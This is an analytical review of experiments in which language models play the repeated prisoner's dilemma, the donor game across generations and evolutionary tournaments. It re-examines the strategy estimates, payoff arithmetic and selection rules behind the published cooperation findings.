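Many strategies can produce the same cooperation rate, so Fontana and colleagues used strategy frequency estimation to find out which strategies the moves resembled. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had applied this method to people in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, and Dvorak (2023) describes software for it in *stratEst*.

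1. The researcher draws up a list of candidate strategies. Fontana and colleagues listed always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and two kinds of random player.
2. For each recorded game, the researcher works out what every candidate would have played in each round against the same opponent.
3. Real players stray from their strategies, so the method allows an error rate ε. If a candidate predicts m of the n moves correctly, it would have produced the sequence with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ × εⁿ⁻ᵐ.
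4. A computer searches for the error rate and the mixture of candidates that make all the recorded games together most probable.

Suppose a model again faces the opponent that defects only in round four of ten. The model cooperates in the first four rounds and defects in the rest, except round eight. Grim trigger predicts nine of these moves and tit-for-tat six. With an error rate of 6%, Dvorak's estimate for one group of students, the probability of this sequence is 0.94⁹ × 0.06 = 0.034 under grim trigger and 0.94⁶ × 0.06⁴ = 0.000009 under tit-for-tat. The moves are therefore about 3,800 times as probable under grim trigger.

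Some evidence suggests that the method works on people. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had subjects state their strategies and found that statistical methods could recover them fairly well from the moves alone.

Random opponents help distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat because they return to cooperation after defecting. They are much less useful for distinguishing grim trigger from always defect, because those strategies differ only until the opponent's first defection, which comes after 1/(1 − α) rounds on average. In a hundred-round game, that is two rounds at α = 0.5 and barely more than one at α = 0.1.

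Fontana and colleagues' scores also differ from the method's usual ones. In the 2011 study, the scores are shares of a population and must add up to one. Fontana and colleagues write that theirs need not, so it is safer to read them as degrees of resemblance.

### The threshold for retaliation

All three models mostly defected against hostile opponents. Llama 2 hardly cooperated up to α = 0.4, and GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds when α was below 0.5. The models often retaliated after a betrayal and seldom went back to cooperating.

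The models rarely defected first, though this is easy against a hostile opponent. If the opponent defects in round one, a model only has to cooperate in that round. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it has to cooperate 100 times in a row, which GPT-3.5 did in more than half of its games.

In the strategy estimates, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled grim trigger until α reached about 0.6 and the always-cooperate strategy above that. No other candidate strategy contributed much to the estimates. The 0.6 threshold is approximate, because the paper reports elsewhere that Llama 2 shifts once the opponent defects in fewer than 30% of rounds, and that GPT-3.5 changes more smoothly, starting at α = 0.2.

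A single rule missing from the list of candidates could explain the shift, such as cooperating whenever the opponent's recent record is good enough. The shift does not show that the models played grim trigger against some opponents and switched strategy for others. A player who uses grim trigger uses it against everybody, and would stop cooperating even at α = 0.9, where the opponent defects about ten times in a game. The table gives the expected number of cooperative rounds in a hundred for three rules, ignoring errors and, for the last rule, the opening rounds.

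| Opponent's cooperation (α) | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Cooperate if the opponent did so in at least 7 of the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 41 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 60 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80 | 88 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 99 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column stays near zero up to 0.4 and climbs fastest between 0.6 and 0.7, as Llama 2's cooperation did. The estimation would match a player with a defection threshold to grim trigger against hostile opponents and to always cooperate against friendly ones, even though the player's rule stayed the same. Llama 2 may not have counted defections, since other rules could produce a similar curve, but tit-for-tat could not, because it would cooperate in about 41 rounds at α = 0.4. A more direct test would use an opponent that is hostile for fifty rounds and friendly for the next fifty. A grim-trigger player would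 never resume cooperation, while a player with a threshold would resume within about ten rounds.

Economists have had the same difficulty when studying people. Romero and Rosokha (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, had students build strategies from if-then rules. Many included a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. Such rules lowered cooperation in long games, but the standard estimation method could miss them.

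GPT-3.5's gradual slope came partly from the randomness of its sampling. When Fontana and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1, its cooperation rose more abruptly with α. The general pattern held for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, with correlations of at least 0.97 between temperatures. They did not repeat the test for Llama 2 because the hosting service had withdrawn access to that model in May 2024.

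### Llama 3's defections

Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds at every α below 1, and in nearly all rounds at α = 1. Fontana and colleagues call this exploitative, but grim trigger shows the same pattern in the table, cooperating in about ten of the hundred rounds at α = 0.9 and in all of them at α = 1. Llama 3 also scored high on their measure of "troublemaking", but that measure counts every defection that follows a cooperative move by the opponent, including those a grim-trigger player makes in response to a betrayal many rounds earlier.

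Defecting throughout would have scored highest against the constant cooperator, earning 500 points compared with 300 for cooperating. Like GPT-4, Llama 3 did not exploit this opponent. In both cases, the games may not have revealed that defection was safe.

The memory window helps distinguish a grudge from exploitation. At α = 0.9, the opponent has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of cooperating ten rounds in a row, in which case the prompt listed no defection by the opponent. (In the paper's sample prompt, the running totals also cover only the listed rounds, so they would not reveal an older defection.) Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, so it must have defected in some rounds where the prompt showed no defection by the opponent. A grudge can hardly explain those defections. The prompt still showed Llama 3's own recent moves and the points they had earned, so it may have been exploiting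 the opponent or just repeating its own moves.

### Nicer than which humans?

No people took part in the experiment, so Fontana and colleagues compare the models with humans mainly by using the two studies of students described above, by Dal Bó and Fréchette at New York University and by Romero and Rosokha at Purdue. They conclude that the models are at least as cooperative as the typical human player, although the conditions in their experiment differ from those in the student studies in several ways.

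| | Language models | Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011 | Romero and Rosokha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Random, never reacts | Another student | Another student |
| End of the game | Known, after round 100 | 50% or 25% chance after each round | 5% chance after each round |
| Average length in rounds | 100 | 1.96 or 4.42 | About 20 (expected) |
| Payoffs (temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff) | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 50, then 32, 40 or 48, then 25, 12 | 50, 32, 25, 12 |
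| Experience | Each game starts afresh | 23 to 77 games | Up to 60 games |
| Cooperation | Varies with α | 10 to 76%, depending on treatment | 56 to 76%, depending on stage |

The difference in payoffs is the smallest problem in comparing the models with the students. Grim trigger sustains cooperation in the models' game if δ is at least 0.5, which lies between the students' thresholds of 0.72 (with a reward of 32) and 0.4 (with a reward of 40). The ending matters more. A known last round gave the models a reason to defect that the students never had, which makes the models' cooperation more striking.

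The comparison treats a friendly random opponent as equivalent to a game that favours cooperation, and a hostile one as equivalent to a game that discourages it. But the students' conditions varied in the reward for cooperating and the chance of another round, while the models' varied only in the partner's behaviour. A student could hope that cooperating would persuade the partner to cooperate, but a model could not influence a random opponent, so the same move in the two experiments is not evidence of the same degree of niceness. The human results also ranged from 10 to 76%, so there is no single human level for a model to exceed.

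Fontana and colleagues count all three models as more cooperative than people in hostile conditions, because the models resembled grim trigger while people tend always to defect. The 2011 study estimated that 92% of its students always defected in the least favourable treatment. Against an opponent that seldom cooperates, however, the two strategies differ only in the first round or two, so the models' extra cooperation is limited to those rounds. The students learned to cooperate less at the start of a game. In their first game under that treatment, 34% opened with cooperation, but the share fell to about 6% after more than a hundred rounds of play. The models' prompts included no earlier games, so 34% is the fairer figure to compare them with.

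Fontana and colleagues judge Llama 3 more like a human in friendly conditions because people mix grim trigger with tit-for-tat. The 2011 estimates only weakly support this. In the treatment most favourable to cooperation, an estimated 56% of students played tit-for-tat, 24% played a strategy that punishes for two rounds, and 12% played grim trigger, a share too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most of the students therefore played strategies that return to cooperation when the partner does, whereas Llama 3 seldom returned to cooperation.

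*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) came closer to matching the conditions by basing its prompts on established experiments with people. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time on average, while several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time. This supports the claim that some language models are nicer than humans, although in that setting the models played against an agent without memory, whereas the people had played one another.

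## Cooperation across generations in the donor game, 2024

In the experiments described so far, the models started each game afresh. In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes published an experiment in which language-model agents passed written strategies on to their successors for ten generations. Societies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew markedly more generous in three of five runs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o societies grew less generous in all five and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash societies showed no lasting trend. Newer releases have since replaced all three models.

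### How one generation plays

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds of the donor game. In each round six agents donate and six receive, and the roles swap in the next round. Each donor can give any number of units, and the recipient gets twice that number. Agents learn from the prompt that their goal is to finish with as many units as possible and that the best-performing half will survive.

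Before the first round, each agent reasons step by step and then writes a one-sentence strategy. Whenever the agent is the donor, the prompt includes this strategy, both players' current holdings, and a record that Vallinder and Hughes call a trace. For example, if a donor meets Anna in round four, the trace lists the share of her resources that Anna gave Ben in round three, the share Ben gave Carl in round two, and the share Carl gave Dora in round one. The trace covers at most the previous three rounds and is empty in the first round.

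Vallinder and Hughes chose this record as the least information that would allow a norm of justified punishment to develop, since it shows the donor how Ben had treated Carl. A complete history would have been more informative, but the models they tried seemed unable to use that much data. The record is always accurate, whereas the agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) have to rely on gossip.

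The trace shows only Anna's latest donation, so a donor can hold a refusal against her only in the following round. An agent in this game therefore can't be unforgiving in the way that GPT-4 appeared to be in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

According to the paper, no agent ever meets a previous partner, which would exclude direct reciprocity. That can't be strictly true of 12 agents over 12 rounds. Roles alternate, so agents who donate in odd rounds meet only those who donate in even rounds, which leaves each agent six possible partners. The rule is possible if it means that no agent donates to the same recipient twice. Repeat meetings should matter little, because the trace shows how a recipient treated the donor only if the two met in the previous round.

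The agents play the whole game twice per generation, with fresh resources, so that each agent is a recipient in the final round once. The six with the highest average scores survive and keep their strategies. The six newcomers see those strategies and scores, and are prompted to modify this advice to create their own strategies. Variation comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations and repeated the experiment five times for each model.

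### From donations to final resources

They measure cooperation by the average number of units that agents hold after the last round. This number rises much faster than generosity, because units received in one round can be given away in the next and doubled again.

Suppose all agents always donate the same fraction d of their resources. Write Dₜ for the holdings of a donor at the start of round t and Rₜ for those of a recipient. The donor keeps (1 − d)Dₜ, and the recipient ends the round with Rₜ + 2dDₜ. Since the roles then swap,

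Dₜ₊₁ = Rₜ + 2dDₜ and Rₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Dₜ, with D₁ = R₁ = 10.

If nobody donates, every agent finishes with the 10 units it started with. When all donors give everything they have, recipients hold 30 units after the first round and donors hold none. Those 30 units then change hands and double in each of the 11 remaining rounds, so half of the agents finish with 30 × 2¹¹ = 61,440 units and the other half with zero. The average of 30,720 units is the highest possible.

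If every agent always donates 50%, the two groups hold 20 and 5 units after round one, 25 and 10 after round two, and 577 and 211 after round twelve, for an average of 394. The final gap comes only from which group received last, which is why the agents play each game twice.

| Constant donation | Average final units |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 30% | 78 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
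| 60% | 931 |
| 70% | 2,240 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 90% | 12,996 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Each additional 10 percentage points donated multiplies final resources by about 1.9 to 2.4. A society that gives 50% finishes with little more than 1% as many units as one that gives everything. A chart of final resources therefore makes small differences in generosity between models look large.

### Results for the three models

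The charts of individual runs in Vallinder and Hughes's extended abstract, presented at a conference in 2025, need very different scales. The third column below gives the constant donation that would bring a society to the top of each scale.

| Model | Top of the scale (units) | Equivalent constant donation | Course over ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6,000 | 81% | Three runs rose, two failed to |
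| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 600 | 55% | Several runs rose, then crashed |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 21% | All five runs fell slightly |

Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the two researchers in early 2025 for The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, put Claude's final scores at between 3,000 and 5,000 units. Those scores are only 10 to 16% of the maximum, but to reach them agents must donate an average of roughly 73 to 79% of what they hold. A Claude society with 4,000 units has 100 times as many as a GPT-4o society with 40, although its agents donate less than four times as large a share.

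Some of Gemini's societies accumulated more over several generations and then lost the gains in what Vallinder and Hughes call a "cooperation crash". The paper doesn't explain these crashes. A moderate drop in generosity could have caused them, since a society that went from giving 53% to 42% would fall from about 500 units to about 200.

The two Claude societies that failed to build cooperation gave averages of 44% and 47% in the first generation, while the three that succeeded gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society whose initial generosity falls below some threshold will end up in mutual defection.

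They proposed this threshold after seeing the results of only five runs. Even if early generosity had no influence on success, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. The most generous failure and the least generous success differ by only three percentage points. A gradual effect, in which each extra point slightly improves a society's chances, would fit the five runs just as well as a threshold. The paper's supplement charts ten more Claude runs with the same settings but doesn't give their first-generation donations. Researchers could test the idea by writing first-generation strategies that donate 40%, 45%, 50% and so on, and running each version many times.

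A larger sample would have been affordable. One run cost $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and 9 cents with Gemini, so a hundred Gemini runs would have cost $9. Two of the five Claude runs failed, so the paper's statement that Claude "reliably" generates cooperative communities is too strong. The difference between Claude and GPT-4o is much better supported, because even GPT-4o's best generation reached no more than about 40 units in the charts.

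At least one later report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), misstates these results. It gives cooperation rates of 80 to 90% for Claude, about 70% and falling for GPT-4, and often below 60% for Gemini. The original paper reports final resources, not cooperation rates, and ranks Gemini above GPT-4o. Agents that donated 70% would have finished with more than 2,000 units each.

### The strategies of generations 1 and 10

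Vallinder and Hughes print sample strategies from the first and last generations. The table paraphrases one pair for each model. Where a strategy is precise enough, the last column gives the average final score if all 12 agents followed it, ignoring small random or periodic adjustments.

| Model and generation | First donation | Later donations | Units if all follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 1 | 40% | Average of the donations in the trace, between 10% and 70% | 172 |
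| Claude, 10 | 62% | Weighted average of the trace plus 19 points, between 28% and 89%, with a lower amount for recipients who gave under 24% | About 9,700 |
| GPT-4o, 1 | 20% | 10 points more if the recipient gave over 50%, 10 fewer if under, at least 10% | 20 |
| GPT-4o, 10 | 6% | 7 points more if anyone in the trace gave over 50%, 4 fewer if anyone gave under 25%, between 6% and 42% | 14 |
| Gemini, 1 | "Moderate" | Adjusted to the latest donations of the recipient and the recipient's partner | Not calculable |
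| Gemini, 10 | "Moderate" | As before, with less weight on the partner and a "dynamic forgiveness factor" | Not calculable |

Agents following Claude's first-generation rule match the donations they see, so a society that starts at 40% stays there. Under the tenth-generation rule, agents give 19 percentage points more than they see, up to a cap of 89%, which they reach in about the third round. No society scored close to 9,700 units, so some agents in those runs must have been less generous or applied their rules loosely.

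GPT-4o's first-generation rule has the opposite effect. It opens at 20% but reduces giving in response to any donation below 50%, so agents who meet others with the same rule immediately drop to the 10% minimum. By the tenth generation, the sample strategy opens at 6%, and another in the supplement opens at 1%.

Strategies grew more complex in all three models, most of all in Claude, but complexity is weak evidence of adaptation. The tenth-generation Claude rule calls for larger donations in the "final 14% of rounds", although the agents don't know how many rounds there are. Another Claude strategy changes direction after round 15, but the game lasts only 12 rounds. Clauses that never take effect can't have helped an agent survive, so at least part of the growing complexity came from repeated rewriting.

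The Claude rule also penalizes an agent more for refusing a miser than for refusing a generous partner, which shows how far these societies were from a norm of justified punishment. The rule weights Anna's donation to Ben at 76%, Ben's donation to Carl at 19% and Carl's at 5%. Suppose Anna gave Ben 30% and Carl gave 60%. The rule awards Anna 60% if Ben had given Carl 80%, but just 47% if Ben had given only 10%, even though Anna then had a reason to be stingy with him.

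Hughes told The Cognitive Revolution about a similar problem. In preliminary experiments, Claude seemed to punish agents who had withheld a donation from a defector as much as it punished defectors. By contrast, he said, people feel almost immediately that it is unjust to punish someone for refusing to donate to a defector.

The rule still gives agents a reason to donate something. If everybody else follows it, an agent that never donates gets back about 25% of each donor's resources, instead of 89%, and finishes well behind the others. But the rule leaves room for moderate free riding, because an agent that always gives 24%, just enough to avoid the special penalty, still gets about 59% and finishes ahead of the others.

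### Three possible causes of the change

Vallinder and Hughes consider three explanations for the rise in cooperation among Claude agents: generous first donations, selection against free riders, and new agents' tendency to rewrite advice to be more generous. Their evidence comes from one run per model, the one with the highest resources in the tenth generation. This choice favours runs in which cooperation happened to grow and leaves out the two failed Claude societies. The same measurements in those societies could have shown which factor was missing.

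In that run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. If these are relative changes, a Claude society that began by donating 54% would have reached about 79% by the tenth generation, which matches the scores of around 5,000 units. The percentage it donated would have grown by less than half while its resources grew about ninefold.

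Initial generosity explains some of the difference between Claude and GPT-4o. It explains less of the difference between Claude and Gemini, whose first donations were almost as large as Claude's. It also explains why a society's donations start high, but not why they kept rising.

Selection could do this if generous agents tended to survive, but the game itself favors agents that give less. In a society where everyone else gives 50% unconditionally, an agent that gives nothing finishes with about 490 units on average, while the others finish with about 215. The agent that gives nothing would almost certainly survive, and newcomers would read its strategy. Generous agents can finish with more units than stingy ones only if donors withhold enough from the stingy ones.

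Vallinder and Hughes compared the donations of surviving agents with those of agents that dropped out. Survivors were more generous in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run. The researchers call the effect quite weak. If each group were equally likely to be more generous, survivors would be ahead in six or more of ten generations 38% of the time. The fair comparison, though, is with a society without norms, where free riders should win nearly every generation. Claude's six generations are some evidence that its societies held free riders back, but they are too few to show that selection increased donations.

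Vallinder and Hughes offer what they call anecdotal evidence for the third explanation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If that happens in every generation, donations will rise or fall even when survival is unrelated to generosity. To test this, they propose comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Their later abstract mentions only the first two explanations.

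Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, pointed out that the donor-game design can't exclude this third possibility, and included a control for it in their own experiment. Their 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the model created a replacement by rewriting a successful agent's prompt. The control condition had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents dropped out, and their replacements inherited rewritten prompts from randomly chosen parents.

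In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the control, where nothing rewarded accuracy, it still rose from 38% to 67%, about half as much. With only ten runs, the rise in the control was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.117), but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out that rewriting alone made the prompts more elaborate and the answers better. Without the control, a reader would have credited selection with the whole rise in the market.

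The donor game is very different from the arithmetic service, and its strategies are rewritten differently. The model that rewrote prompts in the market knew neither the payment rule nor the scores. New agents in the donor game know both and reason about what would succeed, so a more generous strategy may be a deliberate improvement instead of a bias. The same kind of control would still be informative, because if six donor-game agents survived at random and donations rose just as quickly, selection could not be the cause.

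The researchers also tried, though not systematically, to change GPT-4o's behavior through the prompt. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution that the model cooperated when he instructed it to, and that giving every agent the same cooperative personality had a strong effect. Gentler hints, such as a reminder that others may return cooperation, had surprisingly little effect. A prompt could raise a GPT-4o society's initial level of cooperation, but Vallinder found none that made cooperation increase from one generation to the next.

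### Costly punishment

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend x units to reduce the recipient's holdings by 2x. A donation of x adds x units to the society's total, while a punishment of x removes 3x. Experiments with people have found that this option can support cooperation, presumably because the threat deters free riders often enough to make up for the units lost when punishment is carried out.

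| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Increase |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Small increase in absolute terms |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Marked decrease |

Gemini's agents punished in one encounter out of seven and made their societies poorer. Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude used punishment well. More of Claude's runs improved over the generations than in the basic game, though the results still varied widely.

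The rate of 0.06% makes this conclusion doubtful. The experiment had 7,200 encounters (six pairs, 12 rounds, two games, ten generations and five runs), so Claude's agents punished about four times in total. Four punishments can't have enforced a norm in five societies. The threat alone may have been enough, since the prompt warned each agent that others might punish it. The warning could also have changed how the agents understood the game, even if none of them could punish. Repeating the experiment with the warning but without the option to punish would distinguish between these two explanations.

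Chance could also explain Claude's result. If each Claude run has a 60% chance of success, as the basic game suggests, at least four of five runs will succeed about a third of the time. The evidence that Gemini's agents harmed themselves is stronger, because they punished about a thousand times.

### Larger gains and shorter traces

Vallinder and Hughes also tested multiplying donations by 1.5 and by 3 instead of doubling them. In both cases, Claude's cooperation still increased over the generations, Gemini's changed little, and GPT-4o's decreased. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the exact gain from cooperating, at least within that range.

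Shortening the trace from three donations to one had a larger effect. Claude's societies became less cooperative over the generations than with the full trace, and Gemini's limited gains disappeared. With only one donation in the trace, a donor can see that Anna gave Ben little but not whether Ben deserved it.

Vallinder and Hughes allow that cooperation may have fallen simply because agents saw fewer donations and so had a worse idea of how generous their society was. The sample Claude strategies favour this explanation over the possibility that agents had been using the longer trace to excuse justified refusals. They average the donations in the trace, as one would to estimate how much agents usually give, and lower Anna's reward when Ben was stingy.

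### Mixed societies and newer models

Every society in the published experiment ran on a single model, but in practice agents from different companies are likely to meet. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution about one unpublished run with a mixed society. The first generation had four agents of each model, and each later generation added two new agents of each. This society scored slightly higher than the society of only GPT-4o agents, and its score fell a little over time.

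According to Vallinder, the GPT-4o agents did well at first by taking advantage of generous partners, and the others then adjusted their strategies. In the same interview, he guessed that one or two GPT-4o agents would not thrive in an established Claude society because Claude's agents would give them little, but he had not tested this. The two cases start with different numbers of cooperators. A single run can't show how large a majority Claude would need. Since new agents always arrived in equal numbers, no model could have taken over the mixed society completely.

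A programmer, CakeCrusher, has also reimplemented the experiment in *cultural_evolution*, which shows charts from a single run with the paper's settings. One run is not enough to confirm or contradict the original results.

Studies of newer models have kept selection but changed the game and dropped the inherited advice. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Populations of 12 players then competed until one attitude took over. The figures below show how often the cooperative attitude won when all three started in equal numbers and no moves went wrong.

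| Model | Plain prompt | Game disguised as a real-world situation | Strategy revised after self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53% | 45% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 43% | 40% |

Zúñiga Bolívar calls GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four and notes that this reverses OpenAI's last place in the donor game. But the lead is large only in the last column, and it disappears when the prompt disguises the game. The two experiments also measure different things. In the donor game, each agent decided for itself how generous to be. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, the prompt assigned the attitude, so a high percentage means that a model's cooperative strategies beat its own aggressive ones. GPT-5.4 Mini might lead partly because it writes poor aggressive strategies, which earned less than half as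 much as its cooperative ones with the plain prompt.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a market with many kinds of agents. It simulates 512 users who choose an AI assistant and a way of prompting it, and tend to imitate users with better results. The games include contributing to a public good and using a shared resource. Each simulation runs for 2,000 generations, with 100 runs for each game and group size. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, newer models made outcomes worse for the society as a whole. The users copy a choice of assistant and prompt, whereas new agents in the donor game read a predecessor's advice and rewrote it.

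## Prisoner's dilemma tournaments with selection, 2025

Several experiments from 2025 kept the donor game's selection but dropped the inherited advice, so each new copy of a successful strategy had no record of earlier matches. Payne and Alloui-Cros entered language models in seven such tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, mostly against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seldom returned to cooperation after a defection, and it almost never cooperated when matches were likely to end after one round. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation in those short matches and died out. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku forgave most often. All three are small models, and newer releases have replaced them.

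### Seven tournaments

Six of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Each tournament had five phases, and in every phase each player met every other player once, which made 276 matches in the first phase. Matches used Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The seventh tournament started with 20 players: four copies each of three language models and two classic strategies.

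Besides tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, the classic strategies were:

- Suspicious tit-for-tat, which plays tit-for-tat but opens with a defection.
- Gradual, which answers an opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two and so on, then cooperates twice.
- Prober, which opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate, then plays tit-for-tat if the opponent let the defection pass and defects for good if not.
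- Bayesian, which estimates which of four simple strategies the opponent is using and plays the best response to the likeliest.
- Alternator, which switches between cooperation and defection every round.
- Random, which tosses a coin.

Before each move, the prompt gave a language model the rules, the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after the round, and the moves so far. The model wrote a short explanation and then a C or a D. The seven tournaments produced 31,949 decisions.

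The stopping probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75% give continuation probabilities (δ) of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25, and matches that average about 10, 4 and 1.3 rounds. Cooperating with grim trigger, tit-for-tat or generous tit-for-tat is worthwhile when δ is 0.9 or 0.75, though only barely for generous tit-for-tat at 0.75, and is not worthwhile when δ is 0.25.

In the table, "older" means Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and "newer" means Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

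| Tournament | Gemini's cooperation | OpenAI's cooperation | Copies in phase 5 (Gemini, OpenAI) | Most numerous in phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | 2, 2 | Win-stay lose-shift (6), grim trigger (5) |
| Older, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | 2, 2 | Tit-for-tat (3) |
| Newer, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 2, 3 | Bayesian (7) |
| Newer, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 2, 2 | None, all had 2 |
| Newer, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 16, 0 | Gemini (16) |
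| Newer, 10%, with a Random player put back each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | 3, 2 | Bayesian and generous tit-for-tat (4 each) |
| Newer plus Claude 3 Haiku, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 6, 3 | Bayesian and Gemini (6 each) |

Claude cooperated in 95.8% of rounds in the last tournament and finished with five copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so nobody knows how much the final numbers would vary between runs.

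### The reproduction rule

The number of copies in the next phase depends on four steps.

1. A strategy's score F is the average number of points per move over all its copies.
2. The rule divides F by the average score of all strategies present. Each strategy counts once in this average, however many copies it has.
3. It squares the result, multiplies it by the current number of copies N, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Before rounding, the formula is N × (F / average)².
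4. If the total is now too high, the rule removes copies of the lowest-scoring strategy until the total is right, moving on to the next lowest only when the first has none left. If the total is too low, it adds copies of the highest-scoring strategy.

Squaring the relative score makes selection stronger, but rounding can cancel the effect. A strategy with two copies gains a third in step 3 only if the formula gives more than 2.5, which requires a relative score above √1.25 (about 1.118). It loses one only if the formula gives less than 1.5, which requires a relative score below √0.75 (about 0.866). The margins needed to gain or lose a copy shrink as a strategy becomes more common.

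| Copies | Score needed to gain one | Score needed to lose one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% above average | 13.4% below average |
| 4 | 6.1% above | 6.5% below |
| 8 | 3.1% above | 3.2% below |
| 20 | 1.2% above | 1.3% below |

In the tournament with newer models and a 25% chance of stopping, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe 25% as an equilibrium sweet spot that balances cooperators, reciprocators and exploiters. Rounding in the reproduction rule could also explain the result. A strategy that scored 11% above average in all four reproductions would still have ended with two copies. Without rounding, and with the average unchanged, it would have ended with 2 × 1.11⁸, or 4.6. Scores were probably closer together than in the other tournaments, since larger gaps would have changed the number of copies despite the rounding, but they need not have been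 nearly equal.

The other 25% tournament was almost as still. Prober lost one copy and tit-for-tat gained it, perhaps only because step 4 gives a vacant place to the highest scorer. (The article's text has GPT-3.5 declining there, but in its population table both copies survive.)

A tournament with 20 copies of each strategy would be more sensitive, but it would need about a hundred times as many matches per phase. A check that needs less computation would use the match records that Payne and Alloui-Cros have published. The replicator equation could use each strategy's average score against each of the others to track population shares as fractions, without rounding.

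### Grim trigger in the first tournament

Grim trigger rose from two copies to five in the first tournament, while tit-for-tat stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute this partly to Gemini 1.5 Flash, which defected in over a third of its moves and so gave an unforgiving opponent many defections to punish.

The roster also helped grim trigger. Against Random, a player who has switched to permanent defection earns 5 or 1 points with equal probability, an average of 3, while tit-for-tat averages 2.25. Against Alternator, the averages are 3 and 2.5. Refusing to forgive loses no points against opponents who would not have kept cooperating anyway. However, Random and Alternator were also in the third tournament, where grim trigger gained no copies, so their presence alone can't explain its success.

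Luck may also have contributed. Grim trigger gained its third copy in the phase when Random lost one, so it may have received that copy through step 4 without scoring 12% above average. With three copies, it then needed to score only 8% above average to gain another. A lucky early gain therefore makes the next one easier, but a single tournament can't show whether this happened.

Win-stay lose-shift did even better, with six copies. Its weakness is a constant defector, and the roster did not include one.

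### When most matches end after one round

At a 75% chance of stopping, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 17 by the fourth phase. The only other strategy left by then was suspicious tit-for-tat, and these were the only two players that reliably opened with a defection. This success required no skill, since a script that always defected would have played almost exactly as Gemini did. But the same model cooperated in 85.2% of its moves at a 10% chance of stopping, with only that number changed in the prompt.

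In the short matches, GPT-4o mini defected five times out of six after rounds in which only its opponent had defected, close to its rates of 84.5% and 81.5% in the longer matches. This suggests that Payne and Alloui-Cros are wrong to interpret its 95.7% cooperation rate as a collapse into unconditional cooperation. Its overall cooperation rose because short matches consist largely of opening moves, when no opponent has defected yet. Two copies of GPT-4o mini each played 23 matches in each of two phases, so 92 of its decisions were opening moves.

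The result rests on very little data. The article reports five defections in 194 decisions by GPT-4o mini, which would make the cooperation rate 97.4%, but it gives the rate as 95.7%. A total of 115 decisions would fit both that rate and the expected combined length of 92 matches.

GPT-4o mini thus failed to adjust its first move to the chance, stated in the prompt, that the match would end, which is a narrower failing than naive trust. In one explanation, it mentioned that this chance was 75% but still cooperated because doing so might build trust if the match continued.

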